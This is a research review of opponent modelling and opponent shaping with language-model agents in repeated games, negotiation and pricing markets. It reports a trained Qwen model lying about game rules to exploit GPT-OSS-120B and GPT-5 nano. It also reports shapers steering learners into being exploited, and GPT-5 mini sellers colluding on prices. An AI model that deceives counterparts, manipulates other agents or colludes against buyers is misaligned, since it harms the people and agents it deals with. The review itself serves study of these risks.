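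This reacts quickly to a switch, but it suits only opponents that are nearly deterministic. If a hypothesis is right with probability p, V averages 2p − 1, so V stays around 0.7 only if the hypothesis is right 85% of the time. Against an opponent that goes left with probability 70%, the correct hypothesis would average only 0.4. The agent could benefit from knowing that probability, but it would rarely rely on the hypothesis for long. When no hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses the newest one.

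The other addition is a reflection step. After each round, the agent calculates how much more it would have earned from the best reply to the opponent's actual move, then uses this regret to revise its strategy.

Liu, Zhang and Wen tested the method with GPT-4o in four games, with five runs per setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o did best against grim trigger and against two other language models, one prompted to be cooperative and one to act like a person. The new method did best against always defect, tit-for-tat and an opponent that gives in permanently once the agent defects. It also did best overall in rock-paper-scissors and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among three battlefields. In rock-paper-scissors, the hypotheses alone did about as well as the full method against opponents that always play the same move.

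The researchers credit reflection with achieving cooperation against tit-for-tat. The version with hypotheses but no reflection got stuck in mutual defection, while the full method cooperated and tit-for-tat cooperated in return. Cooperating gives up 2 points in the first round but earns more later, so this is the closest any of these methods comes to steering an opponent.

But the regret formula can't have led the agent to cooperate, because it holds the opponent's move fixed and therefore favours defection in every round. The return to cooperation must have come from GPT-4o's reasoning about the record or from some other part of the procedure.

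Liu, Zhang and Wen designed the method for opponents that change, but most of their test opponents follow a single rule. Some of these rules react to the agent's moves, but only the two language-model opponents could have learned. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that the opponent's strategy stays the same and is among the hypotheses.

### Rehearsing both sides before the game

In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model the opponent before play begins. One agent for each player writes a strategy in plain language. In each of four rounds, the model summarizes each player's strategies so far into one average strategy, and the opposing agent writes a new strategy to beat it. The final output is a summary of each player's strategies, which another copy of the model follows during the game.

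For a two-player game, this takes about 20 model calls, and the method adds no further calls once play starts, whereas opponent simulation must be repeated every turn.

The researchers compared it with other ways of writing a strategy on ten games and three negotiation tasks. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The first score below is the average against the strategies from all the other methods. The second is the lowest score a frozen strategy got against an attacking model that rewrote its own strategy ten times in response to match results. Standard errors are between 0.007 and 0.018.

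| How Qwen3.5-35B wrote the strategy | Average score | Lowest score against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Criticizing its own strategy | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Debate between two copies | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Reasoning several levels deep about the other player | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Replying only to the latest opposing strategy | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Replying to the average (the full method) | 0.533 | 0.421 |

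The full method's lead over multi-level reasoning is within the margin of error in the first column but more than twice the standard error of the difference in the second, so the method mainly makes strategies harder to exploit. The strategies are still exploitable, because the two players' scores add up to 1 and a pair of unexploitable strategies, one for each seat, would therefore average at least 0.5.

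The method did best in games with chance or hidden information, such as simple poker. It did badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where its lowest score was 0.125, compared with 0.469 for the version that replied only to the latest strategy. That version had learned to defect. The player with more points wins, so a player who always defects can't lose, while two players who cooperate throughout draw. The scoring therefore gives a strategy no credit for leading the other player into mutual cooperation.

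### Do any of these methods plan for the opponent's reaction?

The methods differ in what kind of opponent they faced and how far ahead they look.

| Method | Opponents in the tests | What the agent considers before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then act | Fixed rules, other models, and people | The opponent's next move |
| Opponent simulation | Language models that saw earlier negotiations | Replies until the end of the current negotiation |
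| Several hypotheses | Mostly fixed rules, some of them reactive; two prompted models | The opponent's next move, and past regret |
| Multi-agent fictitious play | Frozen strategies, and an attacker that adapts between matches | The current match, against an average opponent |

All four mainly respond to the opponent. Two later methods appear to do the same in a more structured way. *SOM* (2026) builds an explicit model of how the opponent makes decisions and uses it to predict moves. *SAGE* (2026) departs from equilibrium play when it has a strong hypothesis about the opponent. In one example from a card-bidding game, equilibrium play would have a 91% probability of bidding 1 for a prize. *SAGE*'s near-certain hypothesis was that its opponent always bids the prize's value, so it bid 2 and won.

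In the game with Left, Middle and Right, the schedule that beat Hedge starts with 500 rounds of Up. Better forecasts alone wouldn't lead an agent to this schedule. Down gives the optimizer at least as high a payoff as Up against every action the learner can take, so an agent that perfectly forecasts the learner's next move and picks the best reply never has a reason to play Up.

Negotiation has the same problem. Suppose a seller can get 10 points in each of ten negotiations by accepting the buyer's usual offer. If it walked away from the first one, the buyer would learn to offer terms worth 15 points from then on. Walking away once would earn 135 points in total, and accepting every time would earn 100. A seller using opponent simulation compares only the rewards in the current negotiation, 10 against 0, so it would accept every time.

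The agent could instead simulate all the remaining negotiations, with an opponent model that learns between them. That would make each simulation up to ten times as long, when the agent already uses around ten times as much computation as the plain model. Errors would also accumulate. With an error of 0.05 at each of the opponent's turns, after three negotiations the bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible reward.

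The opponent model would also have to capture how the opponent learns, which is harder to infer than what the opponent usually does. Good earnings alone wouldn't show that the model had done so, and Xie and colleagues make a similar point about inferring beliefs. Training an agent over whole series of games against varied co-players avoids the need to simulate the opponent's learning, because the payoffs from later games already include the effects of earlier moves.

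## Can a model be trained to steer another agent's training?

Opponent shaping trains one agent, the shaper, on its total payoff over many games while its opponent learns between them, so accepting a lower payoff in one game can lead to higher payoffs later. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did this with a small language model, and their shapers earned close to the maximum possible payoff against opponents in three simple games. In the two games where the shapers earned more than the Stackelberg value, however, the opponents had very high regret, so the results don't show that a shaper can exploit a low-regret learner.

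### The methods before language models

The usual opponent in this field is a naive learner, an agent that learns by reinforcement as if the other player were a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that anticipates how such an opponent will learn. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the agent's expected payoff when the two players have weights θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent changes it to raise

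V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the opponent learns from games against the agent. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change in its own weights would alter what the opponent learns. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and two naive learners averaged −1.98.

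LOLA accounts for only one step of its opponent's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. In its method, M-FOS, each move is a choice of strategy for an entire episode, which is one full repeated game, and the opponent learns from that episode before the next one. The agent is scored on its total over 100 episodes and improves by trial and error over many such runs. Against a naive learner in the same prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14, whereas LOLA averaged −1.30 and its opponent −1.52.

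In larger games, M-FOS uses one network to direct the strategy and another to play it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in SHAPER, a single recurrent network that carries a memory from each step to the next. SHAPER keeps this memory throughout a trial, which is a series of episodes against one learning opponent, and changes its weights only when the trial ends. Its memory of the current episode lets it reward or punish recent moves, and its memory of earlier episodes reflects how the opponent is changing.

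None of these methods suits a language model directly. LOLA needs derivatives for pairs of weights, one from each player. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computing resources this takes grow with the square of the number of weights. Two models with 2 billion weights each have 4 × 10¹⁸ such pairs. M-FOS would need a second model to direct the first. SHAPER relies on a recurrent memory, but a transformer's memory is limited to its prompt.

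### How ShapeLLM works

ShapeLLM, a method Segura and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, follows SHAPER but writes the memory into the prompt. Both players start as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model from 2024 with about 2 billion weights. In each round the model answers with a single token, such as C or D. Any other token incurs a penalty, and the researchers leave those rounds out of the scores.

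A trial has four steps:

1. The shaper and a naive learner play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel copies.
2. The naive learner updates its weights to raise its own payoff within the episode.
3. They repeat this until they have played five episodes, or 100 rounds in each copy.
4. The shaper updates its weights to raise its total payoff over the whole trial.

Both players' prompts contain the payoff table and the outcome of the previous round. The shaper's prompt also lists how often each outcome has occurred so far in the trial, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts keep the prompt short but omit the order of events, as running totals did in the regret experiments on GPT-4. The counts add up to the number of rounds recorded, so the shaper can estimate how far the trial has progressed.

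The shaper's longer horizon changes its best strategy. Suppose a naive learner starts out cooperating in a five-episode trial of the prisoner's dilemma. It will keep cooperating for the rest of the trial if the shaper cooperates in the first episode, but will defect from then on if the shaper defects. In the first episode, the shaper earns 60 points by cooperating and 80 by defecting. If it cooperates and then defects in the other four episodes, it earns 60 + 4 × 80 = 380. If it defects throughout, it earns 80 + 4 × 20 = 160. An agent that maximized its payoff in each episode separately would defect from the start.

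### What the shapers earned

The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies had the same payoffs as the two games at the start of the report, with the shaper as the matcher. In Chicken, each player swerves or goes straight. If only one goes straight, that player earns 3 and the other earns 1. If both swerve, they earn 2 each, and if both go straight, they lose 5 each.

The other two games were meant to encourage cooperation. In the stag hunt, each player earns 4 if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare earns 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare, and a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earns 6 instead of 3 when both players cooperate, and the opponent's payoffs stay the same.

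The table gives average payoffs per round, over five training runs for most entries and ten for some of the baselines.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

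In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often, then cut its cooperation rate sharply. It held the new rate steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, then slowly lowered it until the shaper was defecting almost all the time. In Chicken, early in training, it stopped swerving, and the opponent gave way. Two naive learners in Chicken also ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, but the winner varied from run to run, so both averaged 2.

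The shaper also solved a coordination problem. In nine out of ten runs of the stag hunt, two naive learners settled on hunting hare, which gives each of them a payoff of 1. With a shaper, the players settled on stag in every run. In the modified dilemma, the shaper's opponent earned nearly three times as much as it did when both players were naive learners.

### Did the training cause the advantage?

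The shaper has more information than its opponent, which could explain its success even without shaping. To test this, Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes in the current episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies.

In Chicken, the better-informed learner did seem to benefit, averaging 2.60 against 1.38. But both models had started with a strong tendency toward the outcome that learner preferred. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, this starting tendency changed too, and the better-informed learner lost every run, earning 1.00 against 3.00. A shaper facing an opponent with the same new letters earned 2.99.

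This test rules out information about the current episode as the explanation. It doesn't separate the effects of the other differences between a shaper and a naive learner, which are the counts from earlier episodes, the longer horizon and the speed of learning. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and it updated a fifth as often. A player that changes slowly might win at Chicken just by holding out until the other swerves. Pairing a slow naive learner with a fast one would test this, but the researchers' comparison used the same learning rate for both players.

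The researchers also changed the opponent's starting strategy by choosing different letters for its actions. With I for cooperate and X for defect, for instance, the untrained model cooperated roughly a quarter of the time. Across three starting strategies per game, the shaper earned 3.95 to 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.96 to 0.99 in matching pennies and 2.95 to 3.00 in Chicken. They trained a new shaper for each opponent and often adjusted its training settings, so the results show that the method works from different starting points but not that one shaper can handle different opponents.

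Rewording the prompt had a larger effect. When the payoffs appeared as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 in the prisoner's dilemma and its opponent earned 0.53. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both players began by choosing the same action almost every time, so the researchers had to add an exploration bonus in two of the games. With the bonus, the shaper earned 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in one run of Chicken both players kept swerving.

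### Were the opponents low-regret learners?

Segura and colleagues don't report regret, but the payoffs give a lower bound on it. In matching pennies, a player's regret is at least as large as its loss, so the opponent's was at least 0.99 per round. By the end of training, play was split about evenly between both players showing heads and both showing tails. If the split was also even within each game, either constant action would have earned the opponent about 0, and its regret was about 0.99. If some runs settled on heads and others on tails, the opponent would have won nearly every round by always showing the other side, and its regret was nearly 2.

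Hedge would have done far better than the shaper's opponent, which still lost 0.99 per round when the researchers extended the games to 100 rounds. When tuned to the length of the game, Hedge loses on average at most about 0.26 per round over 20 rounds and about 0.12 over 100, against any opponent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 whenever the other cooperates, plus 1 whenever it defects itself. Always defecting therefore earns at least 1 per round whatever the shaper does. The opponent earned 0.10, so its regret was at least 0.9. The two players' average payoffs imply that the opponent cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. A player's regret in this game equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates, so the opponent's regret was almost 1 per round, the highest possible.

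Segura and colleagues point out that 3.96 is more than the shaper could earn by extortion, which means cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. An opponent can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting. If it earned at least that much, the shaper could earn at most about 3.67, by cooperating one time in three while the opponent always cooperated. The shaper exceeded this limit only because its opponent earned less than 1 point per round. Lu and colleagues also found that their naive learner earned −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. They attribute this to the learner's updates not reaching the best reply in one step.

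The table compares the shaper's earnings with its Stackelberg value.

| Game | Shaper earned | Stackelberg value | Opponent's regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 1 | About 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 | 0 | At least 0.99 |
| Modified dilemma | 5.88 | 1 | At least 0.94 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 3 | About 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3.96 | 4 | At most about 0.04 |

The shaper earned more than its Stackelberg value only against opponents with very high regret. This fits the theory for games with two actions, where low external regret is enough to protect a learner. In Chicken and the stag hunt, the opponent ended up playing the best reply to the shaper, but the shaper earned no more than a player who always went straight or always hunted stag. Such a player would eventually earn almost the same against a no-regret learner.

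In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper cannot steer Hedge, however much it is trained. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so the gap between Hedge's running totals for the two actions grows by 1 each round whatever the other player does. With a step size of 0.2, Hedge cooperates in fewer than four rounds on average, however long the game lasts. Over 100 rounds, any opponent could earn at most about 1.11 points per round from it, compared with the shaper's 3.96.

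The naive learner behaves so differently because its training uses only the payoffs it receives. The payoff table in its prompt shows that defecting always gives a higher payoff, but nothing in its training makes it compare the options. By the end, it was defecting in at most about one round in 200. Each update covers 100 rounds, so most updates would include no defection to learn from, which was also the problem in the bandit experiments.

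In matching pennies, the opponent may also have learned too slowly. Naive learners in that game settled on predictable strategies under the standard settings, so the researchers cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth. The shaper's learning rate was then more than twice as high as its opponent's. A slower learner takes longer to abandon a predictable strategy that the shaper has found.

In the modified dilemma, the opponent cooperated in at least 94% of rounds. If the shaper had kept cooperating, the opponent would have earned 1 point more in each of those rounds by defecting. As with tit-for-tat, whether cooperation was a mistake depends on whether the shaper would have retaliated, and Segura and colleagues don't test that.

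### Can a trained shaper handle a new opponent?

The scores come from 100 games each pair played after training. The opponent's prompt shows only the previous round, so once its weights stop changing it can't learn during a game. The scores therefore describe the pair's final strategies, and the regret figures describe the opponent's. The learning curves are the evidence that the opponent reached its final strategy while it was still learning.

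In the earlier methods, the opponent starts afresh for each trial. M-FOS gives it new random weights, and SHAPER draws a new co-player. To score well, an agent has to learn how to steer a learner from the start of its training, and it can practise this many times. Segura and colleagues describe setting up the players at the start of training, but neither their method description nor their appendix mentions a reset between trials.

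If the opponent is never reset, the shaper steers only one learner, and every trial after the first begins with an opponent that the shaper has already influenced. By the last trials, the shaper would be practising how to exploit a cooperative opponent rather than how to make one cooperate. The shaper's cooperation declines gradually throughout training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

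To test whether the shaper had learned a general skill, the researchers could freeze it, pair it with an untrained copy of the model, and let the copy learn as before. If the shaper now defects from the start, the new learner might stop cooperating before the shaper gains much. The published tests don't include this experiment. Even when opponents began with different strategies, each faced a shaper that had trained with it from the beginning.

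Segura and colleagues suggest that agents that keep training on their own interactions could be vulnerable to opponents who have no access to them. In the experiments, however, the naive learner played all its training games against the shaper. An agent that trained on games with many partners would get only a small part of its experience from each, so steering it would probably be harder.

### Does it work with larger models?

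Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, with single-token actions, in games with two players and two actions each. They suggest that letting agents talk could change the results, because the agents could signal their intentions or negotiate before they move. They also leave open whether larger models would be harder to steer or better at steering.

Piche and colleagues appear to have made the closest extension to a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has about three and a half times as many weights, to cooperate without letting others exploit it, rather than to exploit others. They also showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families that trained against copies of themselves all drifted toward the greedy outcome in three games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

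Their method, Advantage Alignment, avoids LOLA's expensive derivatives. It changes only how strongly training reinforces each move. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average result from the same point. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's move in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

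where A₂(t) is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ discounts over time. The sum is positive if things have recently gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly.

Suppose a cooperative move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is +2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes the move more likely. If the sum is −2, the total is −4, so training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to help a partner when things have been going well and to stop when they haven't, much as tit-for-tat does. It needs the other player's payoffs only during training.

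In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned an average of 2.96 per round with each other, while agents trained without the extra term earned 1.0. The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide coins. Each player sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more, often ten times as much as the other player does. Two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 per round, compared with 27.5 for two greedy agents and 49.9 for two agents trained to maximize their joint payoff.

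Piche and colleagues then ran a test that is missing for ShapeLLM. They froze the trained agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new model against it, in eight runs. The new model learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent punished greed and cooperating earned a higher payoff. So a language model can steer the training of a learner it hasn't trained with, at least toward cooperation. A fixed strategy that returns cooperation and punishes greed is enough, so the agent doesn't need to track what the learner is learning. This works on a learner that maximizes its payoff over the whole game, but Hedge would have kept defecting because it treats the other player's moves as given.

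A frozen model can also do badly against a learner. When Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the smaller model learned to exploit it, partly by lying about which hand wins. This isn't opponent shaping, because the larger model's weights never changed.

Advantage Alignment is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The trained agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 to the partners' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split. The researchers then tried the method on Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion weights, without adjusting the settings for it. All three runs broke down after about 400 training steps, when the model began to produce malformed answers. This failure may reflect poor tuning rather than a limit of the method.

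## Can an agent that adapts during play be exploited by a trained opponent?

The agents that ShapeLLM exploited changed their weights between games. Most language models in use have fixed weights and can adapt only in context. An opponent that trains against such a model over many games can learn how it adapts and exploit that.

How much the opponent gains depends on how the model uses the record of play. An agent that looks for the most profitable reply to its opponent will accept unfair terms, while the opponent can gain little from one that responds to greed by playing greedily itself.

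### What extortion looks like

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose player A cooperates 60% of the time after player B cooperates, and never after B defects. Each time B cooperates, it gives up 1 point in that round and gains 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average in the next. B therefore scores more by cooperating, although A gets an unfair share of the points.

| Other player's strategy | Other player earns per round | The 60% player earns per round |
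|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat, in a long game | About 1 | About 1 |

This is an example of extortion. The extorter earns more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, but only if the other player works out that giving in is worthwhile. Hedge never does, so it would defect almost every round and earn 0.8 points less per round than the player who gives in. Tit-for-tat also refuses to give in, so cooperation soon dies out and the extorter gets no more than a player who always defects.

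As with cooperating against tit-for-tat, giving in has no policy regret but the highest possible external regret, 1 per round.

### Training an agent to work out its opponent

Weis and colleagues at Google tested whether learning to adapt makes agents open to extortion. Their agents, small recurrent networks with a memory of 128 numbers, played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point, mutual defection gave 0, and a lone defector gained 2 while the other player lost 1.

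The researchers trained each agent in games split evenly between two types of opponent. One was another learning agent. The other followed a fixed strategy made up of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers never told the agent whom it was facing, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

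The experiments used two training methods, ordinary reinforcement learning and Predictive Policy Improvement. In the second, the network learned to predict the whole record of play, including both players' moves and its own payoffs. Before each move, the agent used the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifted its choice toward the action with the higher simulated payoff. The resulting games became training data for the next version.

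With both methods, learning agents ended up cooperating with each other across ten runs. They ended up defecting when the researchers changed either of two things:

- When the agents received a description of the opponent at the start, they had no need to infer anything.
- When the pool contained no fixed strategies, they had no variety of opponents to tell apart.

The test without fixed strategies is harder to interpret for the predictive method, because the researchers also replaced its initial training data with games of random moves. Either change could have caused the defection.

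### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by a chain of events, and they tested each link separately.

The first agent trained only against the fixed strategies. Within a single game, it identified its opponent and moved to the best reply. A new agent then trained against the first, whose weights were frozen, and learned to make it cooperate on unfair terms.

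The new agent earned about 0.9 points per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with ordinary reinforcement learning. An extorter in this game can earn at most 1.5 while leaving its victim no worse off than if the victim always defected. The predictive agent earned more than its victim but less than the 1 point it would have earned from full mutual cooperation. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent earned more, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked on that particular network, which isn't quite the same as extortion.

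Finally, the researchers took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. The agents pushed each other toward cooperation within each game, and the changes to their weights made them cooperate even more.

The 60% rule helps explain why. If both players use it, they soon end up defecting, because each cooperative move gets a cooperative answer only 60% of the time. But either player would gain by cooperating more, since each extra cooperative move gives up 1 point and brings back 1.8 on average. As both do so, cooperation lasts longer. Once each player answers nearly every cooperative move with cooperation, a single defection gains 1 point and loses about 3 in the next round.

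The evidence for this last step is the weakest. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the two extorters moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

They suggest that language models could come to cooperate in the same way, since those models also learn in context and train on varied material. This is a conjecture, because their experiments cover one game with two actions and no language models. The last step toward cooperation also requires both sides to keep training. A deployed model with fixed weights is like the frozen agent, which could adapt during play but couldn't learn to resist exploitation.

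### Exploiting a frozen language model

Piche and colleagues tested two language models in that position, both at low reasoning effort. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, and GPT-5 nano, a small closed model available only through OpenAI's paid API. The researchers trained the opponent, Qwen2.5-7B, to maximize its own payoff in Trust-and-Split, the ten-round game in which players talk and then divide coins.

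At first Qwen earned less than GPT-OSS-120B, but after about 50 training steps it earned more, and the gap widened with further training. Against GPT-5 nano, the same thing happened after about 150 steps. The GPT-OSS result comes from three training runs and the GPT-5 nano result from only one.

When Qwen held scissors and the other model held rock, Qwen sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the other model should ask for fewer. The other models accepted this. In a published example, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic but never considered that its opponent might be deceiving it. Each round ends by revealing both hands and both proposals, so GPT-OSS-120B had evidence of greed that it could act on in later rounds.

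GPT-OSS-120B believed a false claim that it could have checked against the rules in its prompt. This differs from extortion, where the agent that gave in to the 60% rule had judged its options correctly. GPT-OSS-120B might have caught the lie with more reasoning, but Piche and colleagues didn't test higher reasoning settings. Both exploited models date from 2025 and have since been overtaken, so the result doesn't show how a current frontier model would respond.

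Exploiting a closed model was cheap, however. The GPT-5 nano run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and about $300 in access fees. The researchers had to play the model many times but needed no information about its weights. They trained Qwen directly against each victim and didn't check whether the same strategies worked on a model it hadn't trained against.

In Trust-and-Split, the models that became greedy by training against copies of themselves told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

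### Agents that answer greed with greed

Advantage Alignment is meant to prevent both outcomes. Piche and colleagues also tested it in a game without messages, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. In each round, each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants. If together they ask for more of an item than is available, they split it in proportion to their requests.

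Suppose two players are dividing ten hats, each worth 10 points to the first player and 1 point to the second. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so the first scores 50 and the second scores 5. If the second player asks for none, the first scores 100. Asking for everything therefore gains the second player 5 points and takes 50 from the first. The values change from round to round, so both players do better over many rounds if each gives way on the items the other values more.

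The table shows how three kinds of agent did against a greedy opponent that always tried to take as much as possible. Each cell gives the agent's average payoff per round, then the opponent's.

| Agent | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

An Advantage Alignment agent lost only about 1 point per round by not being greedy from the start. But two such agents averaged 109.8 each when dividing items, a combined total about 86% of the maximum. They also exploited partners that always gave way, earning 134 to the partners' 102.7.

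The agents lose little to greedy opponents because they behave much like tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, however long the game lasts, an opponent can defect while tit-for-tat cooperates at most one more time than tit-for-tat defects while the opponent cooperates. Extortion relies on regularly defecting while the other player cooperates, which helps explain why the model trained against a frozen agent learned to cooperate instead.

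Telling a model to play tit-for-tat was less effective. An untrained Qwen followed the instruction fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't reliably achieve cooperation in the other two games, where it first had to decide what counts as cooperating.

Piche and colleagues also tested the finding by Weis and colleagues that varied opponents were enough to produce cooperation. During training, their agents faced an earlier version of themselves in about half of their games. Without the earlier versions, agents dividing items fell back to the greedy level of about 83 points. But when they kept the earlier versions and removed the extra term that defines Advantage Alignment, every run became greedy.

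The two results don't necessarily conflict, because older versions of one agent are less varied than randomly drawn strategies, and some of the random strategies reward an agent for cooperating. Testing a language model against the pool that Weis and colleagues used would show whether variety alone is enough.

### Choosing how fast to adapt

In these experiments, the researchers decided who could adapt. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), the players decide this as part of the game. Each player chooses a starting strategy that it learned beforehand and how quickly to change it during play.

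One example is a prisoner's dilemma between tit-for-tat and win-stay/lose-shift, which an opponent can exploit. In equilibrium, tit-for-tat stays as it is and the win-stay/lose-shift player adapts until it always cooperates. Both then earn the full payoff from cooperation.

The main experiments use a market in which two sellers of similar products set prices at the same time, round after round. Each product costs 1 to make, and buyers shift gradually toward the cheaper one or buy nothing. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.22 per round. If both charge about 1.92, each earns 0.34, which maximizes their combined profit. But if one cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 0.41 and the second 0.20.

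Sellers that keep prices high together are colluding, even if they never communicate. In each round, the two sellers earn about 0.23 more between them at fully collusive prices than at competitive ones, while buyers lose about 0.39 by the standard measure of their gains in this kind of model.

Luo and colleagues began with Q-learning programs that set the next price according to both sellers' last prices. They trained 500 pairs until play settled, then computed the best possible reply to each resulting policy and used the results to sort the policies into types. Naive colluders keep prices high with their training partner but lose badly to a best reply. Robust colluders keep prices high even against a best reply. A third type mostly prices competitively.

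Some adaptation is necessary, because most separately trained policies earned less than the competitive profit when the researchers paired them without further learning. To see how much adaptation is best, they had policies with different learning rates play one another. The scores below are averages against a rival drawn with equal probability from ten combinations of policy and learning rate. A score of 0 means competitive profits and 100 means full collusion.

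| Starting policy and learning rate | After 10,000 rounds | After 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Naive colluder, 0.5 | 41.0 | 30.8 |
| Naive colluder, 0.005 | 32.6 | 28.5 |
| Robust colluder, 0.5 | 39.7 | 31.5 |
| Robust colluder, 0.005 | 37.5 | 32.7 |

If sellers update their prices every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months. Over that time, fast learning helped both naive and robust colluders, and it helped naive colluders more because it let them escape from a bad match. Over one month, it slightly hurt robust colluders, whose starting policy was already good and got worse as they changed it.

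When an agent adapts during play, its rival often gets much of the gain. When a naive colluder faced a robust colluder with the slowest learning rate, fast learning raised the naive seller's profit from 0.23 to 0.24 per round and its rival's from 0.25 to 0.28.

Fast learning was still an equilibrium choice in the longer game. Two naive colluders with the fastest learning rate reached about 70% of full collusion, and neither could gain by choosing another of the ten combinations. In the shorter game, the equilibrium consisted mostly of slow, robust colluders. When one seller had lower costs, it usually chose to price competitively and hardly adapt, and collusion mostly broke down.

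### Other learners in the market

Luo and colleagues ran the same test on sellers that use UCB. These sellers colluded more than the Q-learners but were easier to exploit. When the researchers added a fast Q-learner with a random starting policy, it was played 48% of the time in equilibrium, although it had done badly in the market of Q-learners.

One likely reason is that the UCB sellers adapt slowly. Each begins play with up to 5,000 recorded tries of a price. If 5,000 tries earned an average of 0.30 and the next 500 earn only 0.20, the overall average falls to about 0.29, so the seller may keep charging a price that its rival is undercutting.

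The language models played only against each other. Each seller was GPT-5 mini, which chose among four prices in each of 50 rounds. The prompts varied in their strategy advice and in their record of earlier games. Some sellers had a record of play against tit-for-tat or a robust Q-learning policy, and others had none.

Without a record, GPT-5 mini usually charged the competitive price, and two such sellers earned 0.23 each. Two sellers with a record of tit-for-tat and advice to predict the rival and best respond earned 0.29 each. Two sellers with a record of the robust Q-learner and no advice earned 0.30 each. When a seller with the tit-for-tat record and advice played one with the Q-learner record, they earned 0.31 each.

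The sellers with the tit-for-tat record lost very little by adapting. Against a seller with no record, they earned 0.23, slightly more than the competitive profit, while their rival earned 0.25. They could also start colluding again after a long spell of low prices by repeatedly offering a high price until some rivals followed.

These figures come from 40 runs per pairing, and Luo and colleagues tested only six of the 24 combinations of model, advice and record in the market. No seller in this experiment had trained specifically to exploit a language model, so the small losses are weak evidence of how GPT-5 mini would do against the kind of opponent that beat GPT-5 nano.

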